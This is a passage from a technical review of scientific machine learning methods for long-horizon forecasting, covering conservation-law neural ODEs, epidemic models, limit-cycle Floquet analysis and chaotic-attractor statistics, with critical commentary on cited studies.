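Other laws need other constructions. Take the reaction in which two hydrogen molecules and one oxygen molecule form two water molecules. If c lists the three concentrations, the model can be

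dc/dt = (−2, −1, 2) r_θ(c)

The network supplies only the reaction's speed, r_θ, so no output can create or destroy an atom. To predict fractions of a population, the model can evolve a vector u whose length stays 1 and use the squares of its components as the fractions, which are then never negative and always sum to 1.

Yu and colleagues collected nine constructions of this kind in what they call an invariant compiler. The user states the equations and the law, and a large language model writes code for a neural ODE with the matching structure. Their experiments test the resulting models but do not measure how reliably the language model writes correct code.

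Yu and colleagues tested long forecasts on a damped oscillator that heats its surroundings. Total energy stays constant, and entropy, a measure of how much energy has become unusable heat, rises. They trained each model on one trajectory of 1,000 points from time 0 to 30, then ran it to time 60 and to time 300. They gave the penalty method the true formulas for energy and entropy, while the built-in version learned its own. The energy deviation in the table is the average distance from the correct energy.

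| Model | Mean squared error to time 60 | Mean squared error to time 300 | Energy deviation to time 60 | Energy deviation to time 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0048 | 0.0229 |
| Penalty | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0009 | 0.0049 |
| Built-in law | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.95 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |

The model with the built-in law performed best, and its error hardly grew. But even the neural ODE's root mean squared error was only about 0.014.

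Conservation may have helped so much because this oscillator can come to rest at any temperature. The oscillation shrinks to about a tenth of its initial size by time 30 and a hundredth by time 60, so the oscillator is almost at rest for most of the test. Temperature is then a neutral direction, and small field errors along it add up over time. Conservation of energy fixes the resting temperature, because only one value matches the starting energy.

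Yu and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but another of their tests supports it. They repeated the comparison on a damped oscillator without the heat variable. This system has a single rest point and no neutral direction to drift along, and building in the law made almost no difference. Past the training window, up to time 300, the mean squared error was 1.30 × 10⁻⁷ for the neural ODE and 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ for the model with the law built in.

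### Why conservation does not fix the timing

A conserved quantity limits where a trajectory can go, but not how fast it moves. After projection, the spring's learned field is dq/dt = 1.01v and dv/dt = −1.01q. This field conserves the spring's energy exactly but turns 1 per cent too fast, so the forecast's error crosses the threshold of 0.4 at time 40, as shown in the section on measuring failure. That is much better than 6.6, but enforcing energy conservation more strictly cannot extend the forecast further.

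The correction with γ = 1 does almost as well. It leaves the energy 11 per cent too high, but its forecast lasts until about time 39. White and colleagues likewise found that, for the rigid body, projection kept violations near 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 10⁻⁴ for the correction, but did not forecast the state any better.

Yu and colleagues' predator-prey test also suggests a timing error. The system conserves a quantity that acts like an energy. As the built-in model's forecast lengthened from time 60 to time 300, its average energy deviation rose only from 0.00038 to 0.00041, but its mean squared error past the training window rose 21-fold. A constant error in speed would raise the squared error about 16-fold, so most of the growth probably came from the forecast running ahead of or behind the true system.

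A model with a true law built in can even forecast worse than one without it. In another of their tests, the state spirals outwards and must stay on the surface of a cone. The model with this constraint built in violated it by about a million times less than the plain neural ODE, but its mean squared error past the training window was 0.071, against 0.030 for the plain neural ODE.

### Known terms in the equation

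A UDE can supply information about speed. For the spring, it might be

dq/dt = v
dv/dt = −q + U_θ(q, v)

The network U_θ learns whatever the known terms leave out, such as friction. Because the pull is known, the model is less likely to make a large error in the speed of oscillation.

This UDE does not have to conserve energy. If the network learns U_θ = 0.1v, the oscillation grows at a rate of 0.05, as before. A modeller who knows there is no friction can remove v from the network's inputs. The force then depends only on position, and in one dimension every such force conserves an energy. A UDE can also include a correction term that stabilises the total energy. White and colleagues did this for a double pendulum, giving the model the equation for the first arm and letting a network learn the second.

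Even dq/dt = v is a useful assumption. A study by Gruver and colleagues, cited by White and colleagues, found that Hamiltonian networks work well mainly because they assume an equation for acceleration, and less because they conserve energy.

Known terms also stay correct outside the training data. Suppose friction is present and the training states reach q = 1 and v = 1. At q = 5 and v = 5, the true acceleration is −5 − 1 = −6. A tanh network that learned the whole acceleration might level off near −1.2, its value at the edge of the data. If the spring term is known, only the learned friction levels off, near −0.2, and the UDE would give about −5.2.

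The split between known and learned terms is not always unique. The predator equation in the first section was dy/dt = −θ₁y + U₂(x, y), with θ₁ to be fitted. The network U₂ can also learn a multiple of y, so it can compensate for a wrong θ₁ and give the same field. The forecast may be good even though θ₁ is not a reliable estimate of the death rate.

UDEs needed less data than neural ODEs in the studies compared in the section on measuring failure. But in Ko and colleagues' predator-prey tests, the UDE's forecasts were worse than the neural ODE's under all three training methods.

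Pappu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Malware Propagation Dynamics Through Scientific Machine Learning*, compared the approaches on records of the Code Red computer worm. They report that a UDE reduced prediction error by 44 per cent compared with both a conventional equation and a neural ODE. However, the conventional equation takes the observed infection counts as an input and is scored on how well it reproduces a smoothed version of them. The neural ODE receives only the current infection level and the time. A forecaster would not have future counts, so results from any model that takes observed counts as an input measure how well it fits an outbreak, not how well it forecasts one.

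### Four failures on epidemics

Su and colleagues give the clearest evidence that structure can fail. They started with the SIR model, which divides a population into fractions that are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI
dI/dt = βSI − νI
dR/dt = νI

Here β is the transmission rate and ν is the recovery rate. In the related SIRS model, recovered people can lose their immunity and become susceptible again.

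A neural ODE trained on the first 20 per cent of a simulated SIR epidemic failed to predict the rest, even though the susceptible, infected and recovered fractions (S, I and R) were all observed and the model had to keep them non-negative and summing to 1. A version that compresses the data into a hidden state before integrating failed under the same constraints. The constraints exclude impossible populations, but they still allow wrong forecasts, such as one in which half the population stays infected for ever.

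Yu and colleagues had more success with the same law when they trained on 100 simulated SIR epidemics with different starting conditions. The plain neural ODE had a mean squared error of 267 beyond the training window, so some predicted fractions must have been far outside the range from 0 to 1. Building in the law reduced the error to 0.0078. This kept the errors from blowing up, but the forecasts were still imprecise, with a typical error of about 9 per cent of the population.

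In the second failed attempt, Su and colleagues trained the hidden-state model to predict five steps backwards as well as forwards from many points in the record. The forecasts remained poor, whether they trained it on all three fractions or only infections. Backward prediction uses the same stretch of data, so it adds no information about the later epidemic.

Third, they used physics-informed networks and applied the epidemic equations over the whole period, including the forecast period. This worked for SIR data even when only infections were observed. For SIRS data, it worked when all three fractions were observed but not when only infections were, because the loss of immunity made the hidden fractions harder to infer.

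The fourth model was a UDE that kept the SIRS equations and used neural networks for the rates. It forecast simulated SIRS data accurately from infection data alone, but it missed the later waves in real records of influenza-like illness.

### Unobserved variables and changing rates

Infection data alone can be insufficient to determine S and β in the SIR equations. If ν is known, the infection curve determines the rate of new infections, βSI = dI/dt + νI. Subtracting cumulative new infections from an assumed starting value of S gives S at every later time, and dividing the new-infection rate by SI then gives β. So if β can change freely over time, any starting value of S large enough to keep S positive reproduces the infection curve exactly.

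These equally good fits can lead to different forecasts. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population is infected, ν = 0.1 per day and infections are growing by 10 per cent per day. These values are consistent with either β = 0.4 and S = 0.5 or β = 0.25 and S = 0.8. If the rates then stay constant, infections peak at 8.7 per cent of the population in the first case and 13.3 per cent in the second. Conservation of population does not rule out either case, because R accounts for the rest of the population in both.

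Changing rates add the problem discussed at the end of the previous section: the forecaster needs their future values. Su and colleagues' remedy, EpiNode, obtains these from patterns in the infection record:

1. Split the record by frequency into a slow trend, a seasonal wave and a residual.
2. Extend the trend as a straight line, repeat the last seasonal cycle and hold the residual at its average.
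3. Feed each part into its own small neural ODE, and combine their outputs into rates of transmission, recovery and immunity loss. Keep each rate within a range plausible for the disease.
4. Integrate the SIRS equations with these rates.

EpiNode resolves the ambiguity about S by assuming that everyone not infected at the start is susceptible. It had the lowest root-mean-square error on all five data sets:

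| Data | Best other model | EpiNode | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS, constant rates | 0.0046 | 0.0022 | 52% |
| SIRS, changing rates | 0.0247 | 0.0195 | 21% |
| SIR | 0.0305 | 0.0223 | 27% |
| SEIRS | 0.0111 | 0.0041 | 63% |
| Influenza-like illness | 0.0209 | 0.0093 | 56% |

EpiNode's reported advantage of 21 to 63 per cent is over models in their default configurations. Su and colleagues tuned several of EpiNode's settings separately for each data set, so part of the advantage may come from tuning. They also did not test a forecast that repeats last year's influenza season, which would have been a useful comparison because EpiNode uses a repeated seasonal cycle as an input.

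On the real data, EpiNode forecast well in regions with regular seasons, but it underestimated a surge in two regions where peak size changed abruptly.

The inferred rates are less reliable than the infection forecasts. On simulated data with changing rates, EpiNode got the direction of change right 67 per cent of the time for transmission, 51 per cent for recovery and 41 per cent for immunity loss. Guessing would be right about half the time. The model's design guarantees that all the rates lie in plausible ranges, so their plausibility is not evidence that they are accurate.

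### Known steady states

Sometimes a modeller knows where a system will end up without knowing how it gets there. Poudel, Kadeethum and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing Neural Network Extrapolation in Thermo-Fluid Systems Using Steady-State Solutions*, build the final state into the solution:

u(x, t) = u_s(x) + f(t) g_θ(x, t)

Here u is a quantity, such as temperature, at position x and time t, u_s is its known steady state, and g_θ is a network with bounded output. The factor f(t) falls to zero, for example as e^(−λt) with λ learned in training. The forecast therefore approaches u_s over time, whatever the network outputs.

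Poudel and colleagues first tested this on heat spreading along a rod, training on times 0 to 0.5 and forecasting to time 5. The exponential factor gave the smallest errors. Its learned decay rate was 0.986, almost the same as the true rate of 0.987 for the slowest-decaying part of the solution. When they fixed f(t) at 1, the error kept growing.

For fluid stirred by a moving lid, the model was trained to time 0.5 and its forecast was examined at time 1.5. The largest velocity errors were about 0.05 to 0.07, while the flow had changed by up to 0.15 to 0.19 since the end of training, so the model had predicted some of the change correctly. The flow was still far from steady at time 1.5, which makes this a more useful test of the network than accuracy at very late times, which comes from the steady flow supplied to the model.

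The structure requires knowing only the steady state, but these tests also used the governing equations in the loss, so they do not show how well the method works from observations alone. A neural ODE can also build in a known steady state x* by replacing f_θ(x) with f_θ(x) − f_θ(x*), which makes x* a rest point. This does not make x* stable, so nearby trajectories may still move away from it.

### Bounded changes to spatial waves

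Structure can also come from the general form of an equation. A partial differential equation describes a quantity that varies over space and time, and a Fourier transform splits it into waves of different lengths. If the equation is linear and the same everywhere, each wave evolves independently. In a nonlinear equation, the waves affect one another.

Lu, Yuan and Shi (2026), in *Stable Long-Horizon PDE Forecasting via Latent Structured Spectral Propagators*, use this as a template. Their model compresses each snapshot, transforms it and keeps only the longer waves. For each channel of the compressed state, one matrix K advances all the waves, with a separate multiplier for each wave k:

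m(k) = 1 + b tanh(a_θ(k))

The network a_θ can adjust the multiplier, but only between 1 − b and 1 + b. A second network then adds a correction for interactions between waves.

This bound does not guarantee a stable forecast, because it does not limit the size of K. A further penalty pushes K towards a normal matrix. A normal matrix whose eigenvalues all describe decay cannot temporarily amplify an error, unlike the two-variable example in the section on error growth.

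To test extrapolation, Lu and colleagues trained models to predict 50 steps, then ran them for 90 steps from new starting states and scored only steps 51 to 90. On a simulation of shallow water, the structured model had a relative error of 0.0449, slightly worse than the 0.0436 of F-FNO, an existing Fourier model. The structured model had a smaller worst-point error than F-FNO (0.26 against 0.47) and much smaller errors at the boundaries. Two of the other models had relative errors of 183 and 3.6 × 10¹¹.

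Their experiments do not isolate the effect of the bounded multiplier on extrapolation. Accuracy fell when they removed the whole linear part and when they separately removed the interaction correction, but they tested both changes only within the supervised steps.

### When the assumed law is wrong

Imposing a false law can make a forecast worse than imposing none. If a modeller imposes energy conservation on the spring with friction as a hard constraint, the forecast oscillation stays at its starting size forever, while the true one falls to 53 per cent in one turn. A correction compromises between the law and the learned friction. If the network has learned the friction correctly and γ = 1, the forecast keeps oscillating at about 91 per cent of its starting size.

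A weaker law may avoid the problem. Yu and colleagues include a construction that allows energy to fall but not rise. For the spring it could take the form

dq/dt = ∂H_θ/∂v
dv/dt = −∂H_θ/∂q − s_θ² ∂H_θ/∂v

The square s_θ² cannot be negative, so the last term can only remove energy. The model can learn friction, or set s_θ to zero if there is none.

Su and colleagues also tested epidemic models whose equations didn't match the data. EpiNode assumes SIRS dynamics, but it had the lowest error on data from an SEIRS model, in which people pass through an exposed stage before becoming infectious. Its adjustable rates probably compensated for some of the difference. The SIR data were an easier case, since an SIRS model becomes an SIR model when nobody loses immunity.

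The choice of equations still matters when the rates are flexible. Su and colleagues ran one physics-informed method with two sets of equations, SIRS and SEIRm. SEIRm includes exposure and deaths. Across the five data sets, its errors were 1.4 to 4.6 times as large as those with SIRS. SEIRm did worse even on the SEIRS data, although SIRS lacks the exposed stage.

An error in the steady state directly affects the forecast. In a three-dimensional heat-transfer test, Poudel and colleagues first used a network to estimate the steady state, and the forecasts settled on that inaccurate estimate. The error fell drastically when they trained that part of the model on a steady state from a conventional solver. The method is also unsuitable for a system with several attractors unless the modeller knows which one the trajectory will reach.

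Before imposing a conservation law, a modeller can check it by calculating the supposedly constant quantity along the recorded trajectory. For the spring with friction, the energy falls by about 70 per cent in one cycle, which is easy to see even in noisy data. The check covers only the recorded period, so it cannot show that the law will continue to hold. A population, for example, may be nearly constant during a short outbreak but change through births, deaths and migration over several years.

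### Whether the plain neural ODE had an equal chance

Structured models usually receive more design effort than the neural ODEs they are compared with. White and colleagues' comparison is less affected by this imbalance than most, because their models differ mainly in the correction term. But they also tested an augmented neural ODE, which adds extra components to the state and imposes no law, and it stayed stable on the orbit problem without the correction. Janvier and colleagues likewise avoided runaway forecasts on orbits by training on five-step segments instead of two-step ones. The plain neural ODE's divergence on this problem therefore does not show that it needs a conservation law to stay stable.

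In Yu and colleagues' heat test, the model with known laws built in also had an invertible network with eight blocks, which the plain neural ODE lacked, so some of the improvement may come from that network. Some may also be due to chance, because the results come from one training trajectory and don't show how much they vary across random seeds.

A fairer test would give every model the same data, the same number of tuning trials and similar computing time. For penalty methods, tuning should include λ. The researcher can then remove only the law from the best structured model, retrain it and compare the two versions on the same starting states. In the heat test, that would mean keeping the invertible network but letting it learn an unrestricted field.

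## Forecasting sustained oscillations

Conserving energy kept the spring's forecast on the right circle but did not keep its timing right. Forecasts of a heartbeat, a chemical oscillator or the vortices behind a bridge pier can have the same problem. These systems usually have a stable limit cycle, which removes errors in an oscillation's shape and size but not in its timing.

### Orbital error and phase error

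Orbital error is the distance from the predicted state to the nearest point on the true orbit. Phase error is how far the forecast runs ahead of or behind the true system along the orbit, as a fraction of a cycle.

Suppose the true orbit is a circle of radius 1, and a forecast stays exactly on that circle but its period is wrong by 1 per cent. The pointwise error is the straight-line distance between the predicted and true states at the same moment.

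| Periods elapsed | Phase error (cycles) | Pointwise error | Orbital error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

After 50 periods the model's forecast is in antiphase, so it predicts a trough at every peak. A constant forecast at the centre of the circle has a pointwise error of 1, and from about the 17th period the model's error is larger than that, even though the model has the right amplitude and waveform and almost the right period, and the constant forecast predicts no oscillation.

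Which error matters depends on how the forecast is used. An engineer checking whether a vibration will stay within safe limits needs the right orbit, while a doctor timing a drug to a patient's body clock needs the right phase.

Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets*, tested forecasts of fluid flow past a cylinder, where vortices form and detach in a regular cycle. They trained models on the period when the vortices were still growing, then forecast from a state almost on the cycle. Their own model produced a plausible oscillation whose phase was slightly off, while two comparison models failed to reproduce the cycle.

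That model has a stable closed curve built in. An invertible network maps the state to coordinates in which the curve is a circle, and a correction to the learned vector field moves states onto the circle and keeps them there. This construction does not set how fast the state moves around the curve, so the timing must still be learned from the data.

### What a return map measures

A return map shows how a limit cycle corrects errors. Given a line across the orbit, the map takes each point where a trajectory crosses the line to its next crossing, one circuit later.

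In the circle field from the first section with c = 0.05, the radius follows dr/dt = 0.05r(1 − r²). A trajectory that starts at r = 1.1 on a line drawn outwards from the centre crosses that line again at r = 1.050, 1.026 and 1.013 on its next three circuits. The limit cycle always crosses at r = 1. Close to the cycle, each circuit multiplies a trajectory's displacement from it by 0.53. This factor is a Floquet multiplier. The Floquet exponent is the corresponding rate, ln(0.53) divided by the period of 6.28, which is −0.1 here.

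The return map records where a trajectory crosses the line but not when. If two copies of the system are on the cycle a tenth of a period apart, the second passes through the same states as the first, always a tenth of a period later. The field depends only on the state, so this delay never changes, and the multiplier for a displacement along the orbit is exactly 1. A state knocked off the cycle may also gain or lose time as it returns, and that shift is permanent.

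If the learned period is slightly wrong, the gap widens by the same amount in every circuit.

### Linear error growth

Li and Matzakos turn this into a bound on the forecast error. If T is the true period, the error at time t is at most

Cε(1 + t/T)

Here ε is the model's largest error over slightly more than one period, and C depends on the system but not on ε or t. The error therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of periods, as in the neutral regime in the section on error growth. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

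- The true system has a rule that does not change with time, and a limit cycle that attracts nearby states exponentially.
- The learned field is smooth and has no time input.
- The error over one period is at most ε from every starting state in a tube around the orbit, and ε is small enough.
- The learned return map contracts, so its multipliers are all below some fixed number less than 1.

The proof applies Grönwall's inequality to one circuit at a time, so the exponential factor in the bound covers only one circuit. Each return shrinks the errors across the orbit that remain from earlier circuits. For example, if every circuit multiplies the existing error by 0.53 and adds 0.01, the total never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.021. Errors along the orbit don't shrink, so the timing error grows by up to a fixed multiple of ε per circuit.

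Li and Matzakos show that a model whose only fault is a slightly wrong period produces error that grows linearly until the phase error approaches half a cycle. They do not calculate C for their trained models, so the theorem gives the form of the growth but not a usable horizon. A low training loss does not establish the third assumption, because they compute the loss from a single starting state on the orbit.

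### Saturated activations

The fourth assumption can also fail. Matzakos (2026), in *Activation Saturation and Floquet Spectrum Collapse in Neural ODEs*, proves that a network cannot contract strongly if its units operate where their response is nearly flat. The argument concerns networks without a time input:

1. Each unit applies a function such as tanh to a weighted sum of its inputs, the pre-activation. By the chain rule, the network's Jacobian is a product of its weight matrices and, between them, diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of the units.
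2. The size of a product of matrices is at most the product of their sizes. Suppose that q layers are saturated, meaning that every unit in them has a slope of at most δ throughout a convex region containing the orbit. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the other layers cannot increase the bound. The Jacobian's size is then at most C = Wδ^q, where W is the product of the sizes of the weight matrices.
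3. A small displacement u from the orbit changes at the rate Ju, where J is the Jacobian. It therefore cannot grow or shrink at a rate faster than C.
4. Every Floquet exponent lies between −C and C, and over a period T every multiplier lies between e^(−CT) and e^(CT).

If every pre-activation in one layer of a tanh network is at least 3 in magnitude, the slope of tanh in that layer is at most 1 − tanh²(3), or about 0.0099. With W = 10, C is about 0.099, so the network can't contract faster than a rate of about 0.1. At least 54 per cent of any displacement therefore remains after a period of 6.28. The circle field with c = 0.5 contracts at a rate of 1, about ten times this limit. A second layer this saturated would lower the limit to about 0.001.

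Saturation has to hold along the whole orbit and in every unit of the layer. If a single pre-activation passes through zero, the slope there is 1 and the layer no longer tightens the bound. Activations that keep rising, such as ReLU and SiLU, also escape the theorem when their inputs are positive. (SiLU is a smooth function that approaches zero for large negative inputs and a straight line of slope 1 for large positive ones.)

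Matzakos had to impose saturation to demonstrate the effect in a 256-unit network whose target was a circular limit cycle. An offset kept all the pre-activations positive, and a scale factor pushed them further into the flat region of the activation function. At twice the original scale, displacements shrank to 8 per cent of their size over one period. They shrank only to about 95 per cent at four times the original scale, and did not measurably shrink at seven times. Without the offset, pre-activations crossed zero and the bound grew with the scale instead of falling. In a separate 32-unit network without an imposed offset, the largest activation slope at the test point was 0.993 before scaling, so ordinary training had left at least one unit almost completely unsaturated.

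Matzakos argues that the training loss does not reveal this problem, but the low loss cited as evidence was measured on the network at its original scale. Severe saturation should usually make the fit noticeably worse. A field that carries a state round a circle of radius 1 in 6.28 time units needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, the frictionless spring's value. The network in the example above is limited to a constant of 0.099, so it could not reproduce this motion. A network that does reproduce it has C of at least 1. The theorem then allows multipliers as small as 0.002, so it rules out only extremely strong contraction for a circular orbit that the model already fits.

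### The Morris–Lecar evidence

Matzakos proposes that the theorem explains results on the Morris–Lecar model, two equations for the voltage of a muscle fibre and the opening of its potassium channels. According to Matzakos, tanh networks failed in all three regimes tested and SiLU solved the problem each time.

The original experiment does not support this. Matzakos and Sfyrakis (2026), in *Comparing Physics-Informed and Neural ODE Approaches for Modeling Nonlinear Biological Systems*, report that the tanh network reproduced the oscillations in two regimes, explaining at best 99 per cent of the voltage variation in one and 95 per cent in the other. It failed only in the homoclinic regime, where the cycle passes close to an unstable rest point and lingers there. It explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in that regime, and longer training did not help. SiLU visibly improved the result,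 but Matzakos and Sfyrakis write that "significant deviations remain".

The cause of the homoclinic failure is also uncertain. Matzakos suggests that voltage swings of 30 to 40 mV pushed the tanh units into saturation, but the experiment rescaled the voltages to between 0 and 1 before they reached the network, and nobody measured the units' slopes. All the errors measured fit inside the training window, so they are not evidence about long forecasts. SiLU is worth trying when a tanh network cannot hold an oscillation, but a modeller who suspects saturation can check for it by recording the largest slope in each layer along the orbit.

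### The Floquet loss

Li and Matzakos try to train the contraction in. For a two-component system without a time input, they use an exact formula for the multiplier. The divergence of a field is the sum of the diagonal entries of its Jacobian, and gives the rate at which a small patch of states expands. After one circuit, a displacement along the orbit is the same size as before, so any change in the patch's area comes from contraction or expansion across the orbit. The multiplier is therefore

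ρ = exp(∫ div f dt)

with the integral taken over one period. For the circle field with c = 0.05, the divergence is −0.1 all along the orbit, so ρ = e^(−0.628) = 0.53, which matches the crossings above.

The Floquet loss adds a penalty to the usual data loss whenever this value exceeds a target ρ*:

μ max(0, ρ − ρ*)²

The constant μ sets the weight of the penalty. At intervals during training, the procedure runs the model until it settles onto an orbit, then samples that orbit and recalculates ρ there.

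In their tests, Li and Matzakos set ρ* just above the true multiplier. A modeller with one clean recording of the cycle would not know the true multiplier, for the same reason that c could not be determined from the recording in the first section. Estimating the multiplier requires recordings of the system returning to its cycle after a disturbance.

### A periodic clock as an input

Li and Matzakos also give the network two time inputs, sin(2πt/T) and cos(2πt/T), where T is the known period. Because these inputs repeat, they stay within their training range during a long forecast, unlike t itself.

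They tested the clock and the Floquet loss on the Stuart–Landau system, which has a circular limit cycle, and the van der Pol oscillator, which has a less regular one. For comparison, they gave other models plain time, reset to zero after each period. To measure contraction, they used the stroboscopic map, which takes each state to the state exactly one period later. (A return map instead takes the state at one crossing of a fixed line to the state at the next crossing, however long that takes.) The table gives the median size of the stroboscopic map's largest multiplier across 15 models.

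| System | Time input | Without Floquet loss | With Floquet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart–Landau | Periodic clock | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Stuart–Landau | Plain time | 0.532 | 0.483 |
| Van der Pol | Periodic clock | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Van der Pol | Plain time | 0.695 | 0.387 |

The clock mattered much more than the Floquet loss. In 119 of the 120 models the largest multiplier was below 1, so the learned orbit was stable. The exception was a van der Pol model with plain time and no Floquet loss, whose forecast diverged during a run of 300 periods.

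With a clock input, the Floquet loss is also less reliable. A displacement along the orbit no longer has to keep its size, so the divergence formula gives only the product of the two multipliers. In one variant of the van der Pol model, the product was 0.155, so the orbit seemed very stable, but one multiplier was 1.256, which makes it unstable.

### Why strong contraction loses the phase

The small multipliers in the table also have a drawback. In the true system, every state on the orbit returns to its starting point after exactly one period, so the true stroboscopic map leaves the whole orbit in place. A contracting map instead draws all states towards a single fixed one.

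Li and Matzakos prove that an exactly periodic learned field therefore cannot have both a small one-period error and a strongly contracting stroboscopic map:

1. Suppose the learned map shrinks every distance to at most q times its previous value, where q is less than 1, on a set that includes the orbit and the map's fixed state.
2. Let σ be the largest distance by which the map moves any state on the true orbit. The true system returns these states exactly, so σ is also the model's largest one-period error on the orbit.
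3. A state at distance d from the fixed state ends up at most qd away from it. It has therefore moved at least (1 − q)d, so d is at most σ/(1 − q).
4. The whole orbit lies within that distance of a single point. If its diameter is D, then D ≤ 2σ/(1 − q), and so σ ≥ (1 − q)D/2.

For a circle of diameter 2 and q = 0.1, there is a starting state from which the error after one period is at least 0.9. This bound holds regardless of the amount of data or the size of the network. A second version of the proof needs only the multipliers at a single state, which the experiments measured, but it gives a looser bound.

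In practice, the model's oscillation loses its starting phase and synchronizes with the model's clock. Li and Matzakos showed this by starting a model twice from the same state near the cycle, once with the clock at its training phase and once with it set half a period later. This shift raised the largest error over eight periods from 0.26 to 4.90 on the van der Pol oscillator, about the width of the cycle, and from 0.21 to 0.63 on the Stuart–Landau system. Yet all four runs ended within about 0.01 of the true orbit.

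They also prove that if such a model's learned orbit is stable and close to the true one, a forecast that starts near enough to the map's fixed state still stays close to the true orbit forever, with no error term that grows linearly with time. That is enough for simulating a typical cycle. To predict timing as well, the forecaster should set the clock to match the starting state's position on the cycle. The period is an assumption supplied to the model, so if it is 1 per cent wrong, the forecast will drift as in the first table.

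### Cold and warm starts

The linear bound applies to models without a clock, and these were harder to train. Li and Matzakos used the same procedure to train ten of them from random weights (a cold start). None learned a closed orbit, and every forecast settled at a rest point.

They then tried a warm start, in which they copied the weights from trained clock models, replaced the clock's contribution with its average over a period and continued training with the Floquet loss. None of the copied models had a closed orbit at first. After further training, all five Stuart–Landau models and four of the five van der Pol models had a stable closed orbit.

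Li and Matzakos consider the cold-start failures consistent with the saturation theorem. But the warm-started models had the same architecture, including tanh units, and most succeeded. The network can therefore represent a stable cycle, and at least part of the difficulty is finding suitable weights.

The learned cycles contracted more weakly than the real ones. Their multipliers were about 0.66 on Stuart–Landau, where the true value is 0.285, and 0.13 to 0.18 on van der Pol, where it is 0.039. At first the forecast error grew by 0.09 to 0.16 per period, consistent with linear growth. The Stuart–Landau cycle has a radius of only 0.32, so an increase of 0.11 per period corresponds to an error of about 5 per cent in the learned period. With an error threshold of 0.4 times the radius, such a forecast lasts little more than one cycle.

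### Checking a trained model

A modeller can measure a learned cycle before relying on a long run.

1. Rule out false damping or growth from the training solver by rerunning the field with smaller steps. Then run the model from several starting states until successive circuits agree. If it settles at a rest point or keeps growing, it has not learned the oscillation.

2. Measure the amplitude of every component over one circuit and compare it with the data. Plot the predicted orbit over the recorded one as well, because two orbits can have the same amplitude and different shapes.

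3. Measure the period from the times at which one component rises through its average value, using many circuits and interpolating between solver steps. Divide the largest acceptable phase error by the relative error in the period to get the usable horizon in cycles. With a 1 per cent error and a tolerance of a tenth of a cycle, the horizon is ten cycles. The data limit this estimate too. If the record covers ten cycles and each crossing time is uncertain by 2 per cent of a cycle, the period is uncertain by about 0.3 per cent. Even a perfect fit could then be a quarter-cycle out after about 90 cycles.

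4. Measure the contraction. Push the model slightly off its cycle, record the state at each crossing and divide each distance from the cycle's own crossing point by the one before. With the crossings 1.1, 1.050, 1.026 and 1.013, the ratios are about 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that the cycle is unstable, and one just below 1 means that small errors in the field can build up into a large orbital error. In systems with more than two components, push in several directions or calculate all the multipliers. If there are recordings of the real system recovering from a disturbance, compare the ratios.

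5. If the model has a clock input, start it from one state at several clock phases. If the runs fall into step with each other, the model is following its clock and not the phase of the starting state.

6. Report orbital and phase errors separately. If the orbit is right and only the timing has drifted, one new observation of a peak is enough to put the forecast back in step.

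## Forecasting chaotic systems

Timing errors on a limit cycle grow only linearly with time, but errors on a chaotic attractor grow exponentially. After enough Lyapunov times, the forecast is no closer to the true state than a random state from the attractor would be. It may still be useful for predicting long-run statistics, just as a climate model can predict how often it rains in April without predicting the weather on any particular day.

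### Losing the trajectory but keeping the statistics

A small error grows tenfold in about 2.3 Lyapunov times, so the forecast loses one correct decimal digit in that time. Better measurements or a better model can delay the forecast's failure but cannot slow this loss, because the system's own dynamics set the rate.

The doubling map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part, so 0.37 leads to 0.74, 0.48, 0.96 and 0.92. A small gap between two numbers doubles at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Two starting numbers that differ by 0.001 are 0.128 apart after seven steps. But from almost any starting number, the numbers it produces eventually spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them lie below 0.1 and their average is 0.5.

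This even spread is an invariant measure, a distribution of states that the dynamics leaves unchanged. If we draw many numbers evenly from 0 to 1 and double them all, the new numbers are evenly spread too. The frictionless spring on its circle of radius 1 also has an invariant measure. The weight moves slowest near the ends of its swing, so it spends only a third of its time in the middle half of its range.

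A system can have several invariant measures. The doubling map sends 0 to 0, so a distribution concentrated at 0 is also invariant, although almost no starting number ever reaches 0. A forecaster wants the physical measure, which gives the long-run averages from typical starting states.

### Comparing long-run behaviour

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that states must move to turn one distribution into the other. When the state has a single component, we can sort two equal-sized sets of states, pair them in order and average the absolute differences. For the sets 1, 2, 6 and 2, 3, 4, the differences are 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is about 1.33, in the same units as the state.

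Another common method divides the state space into boxes and compares the share of states in each. Durstewitz and colleagues caution that the result depends on box size, because large boxes hide fine detail and small ones are mostly empty. The Wasserstein distance needs no boxes and is less sensitive to small shifts in an attractor's position.

The Lyapunov spectrum is the full list of Lyapunov exponents, one for each component of the state. For the Lorenz system, they are about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. In one time unit, a tiny ball of starting states therefore stretches about 2.5-fold in one direction, keeps its length along the trajectory and shrinks about two-million-fold in the remaining direction. This strong contraction makes the attractor almost a surface. Its Kaplan–Yorke dimension, an estimate calculated from the spectrum, is 2 + 0.9/14.5, or about 2.06.

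Suppose a model follows the Lorenz equations at half speed. It visits the same states in the same proportions, so its Wasserstein distance from the true system is zero. The error is visible in the Lyapunov exponents, which are all halved, and in the power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency.

All these measures need long runs. Durstewitz and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 to 10,000 time steps, not counting the initial stretch in which the model settles onto its attractor. Two finite runs of the true system differ slightly, and the distance between them shows the smallest error the test can detect.

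### A small test error and the wrong attractor

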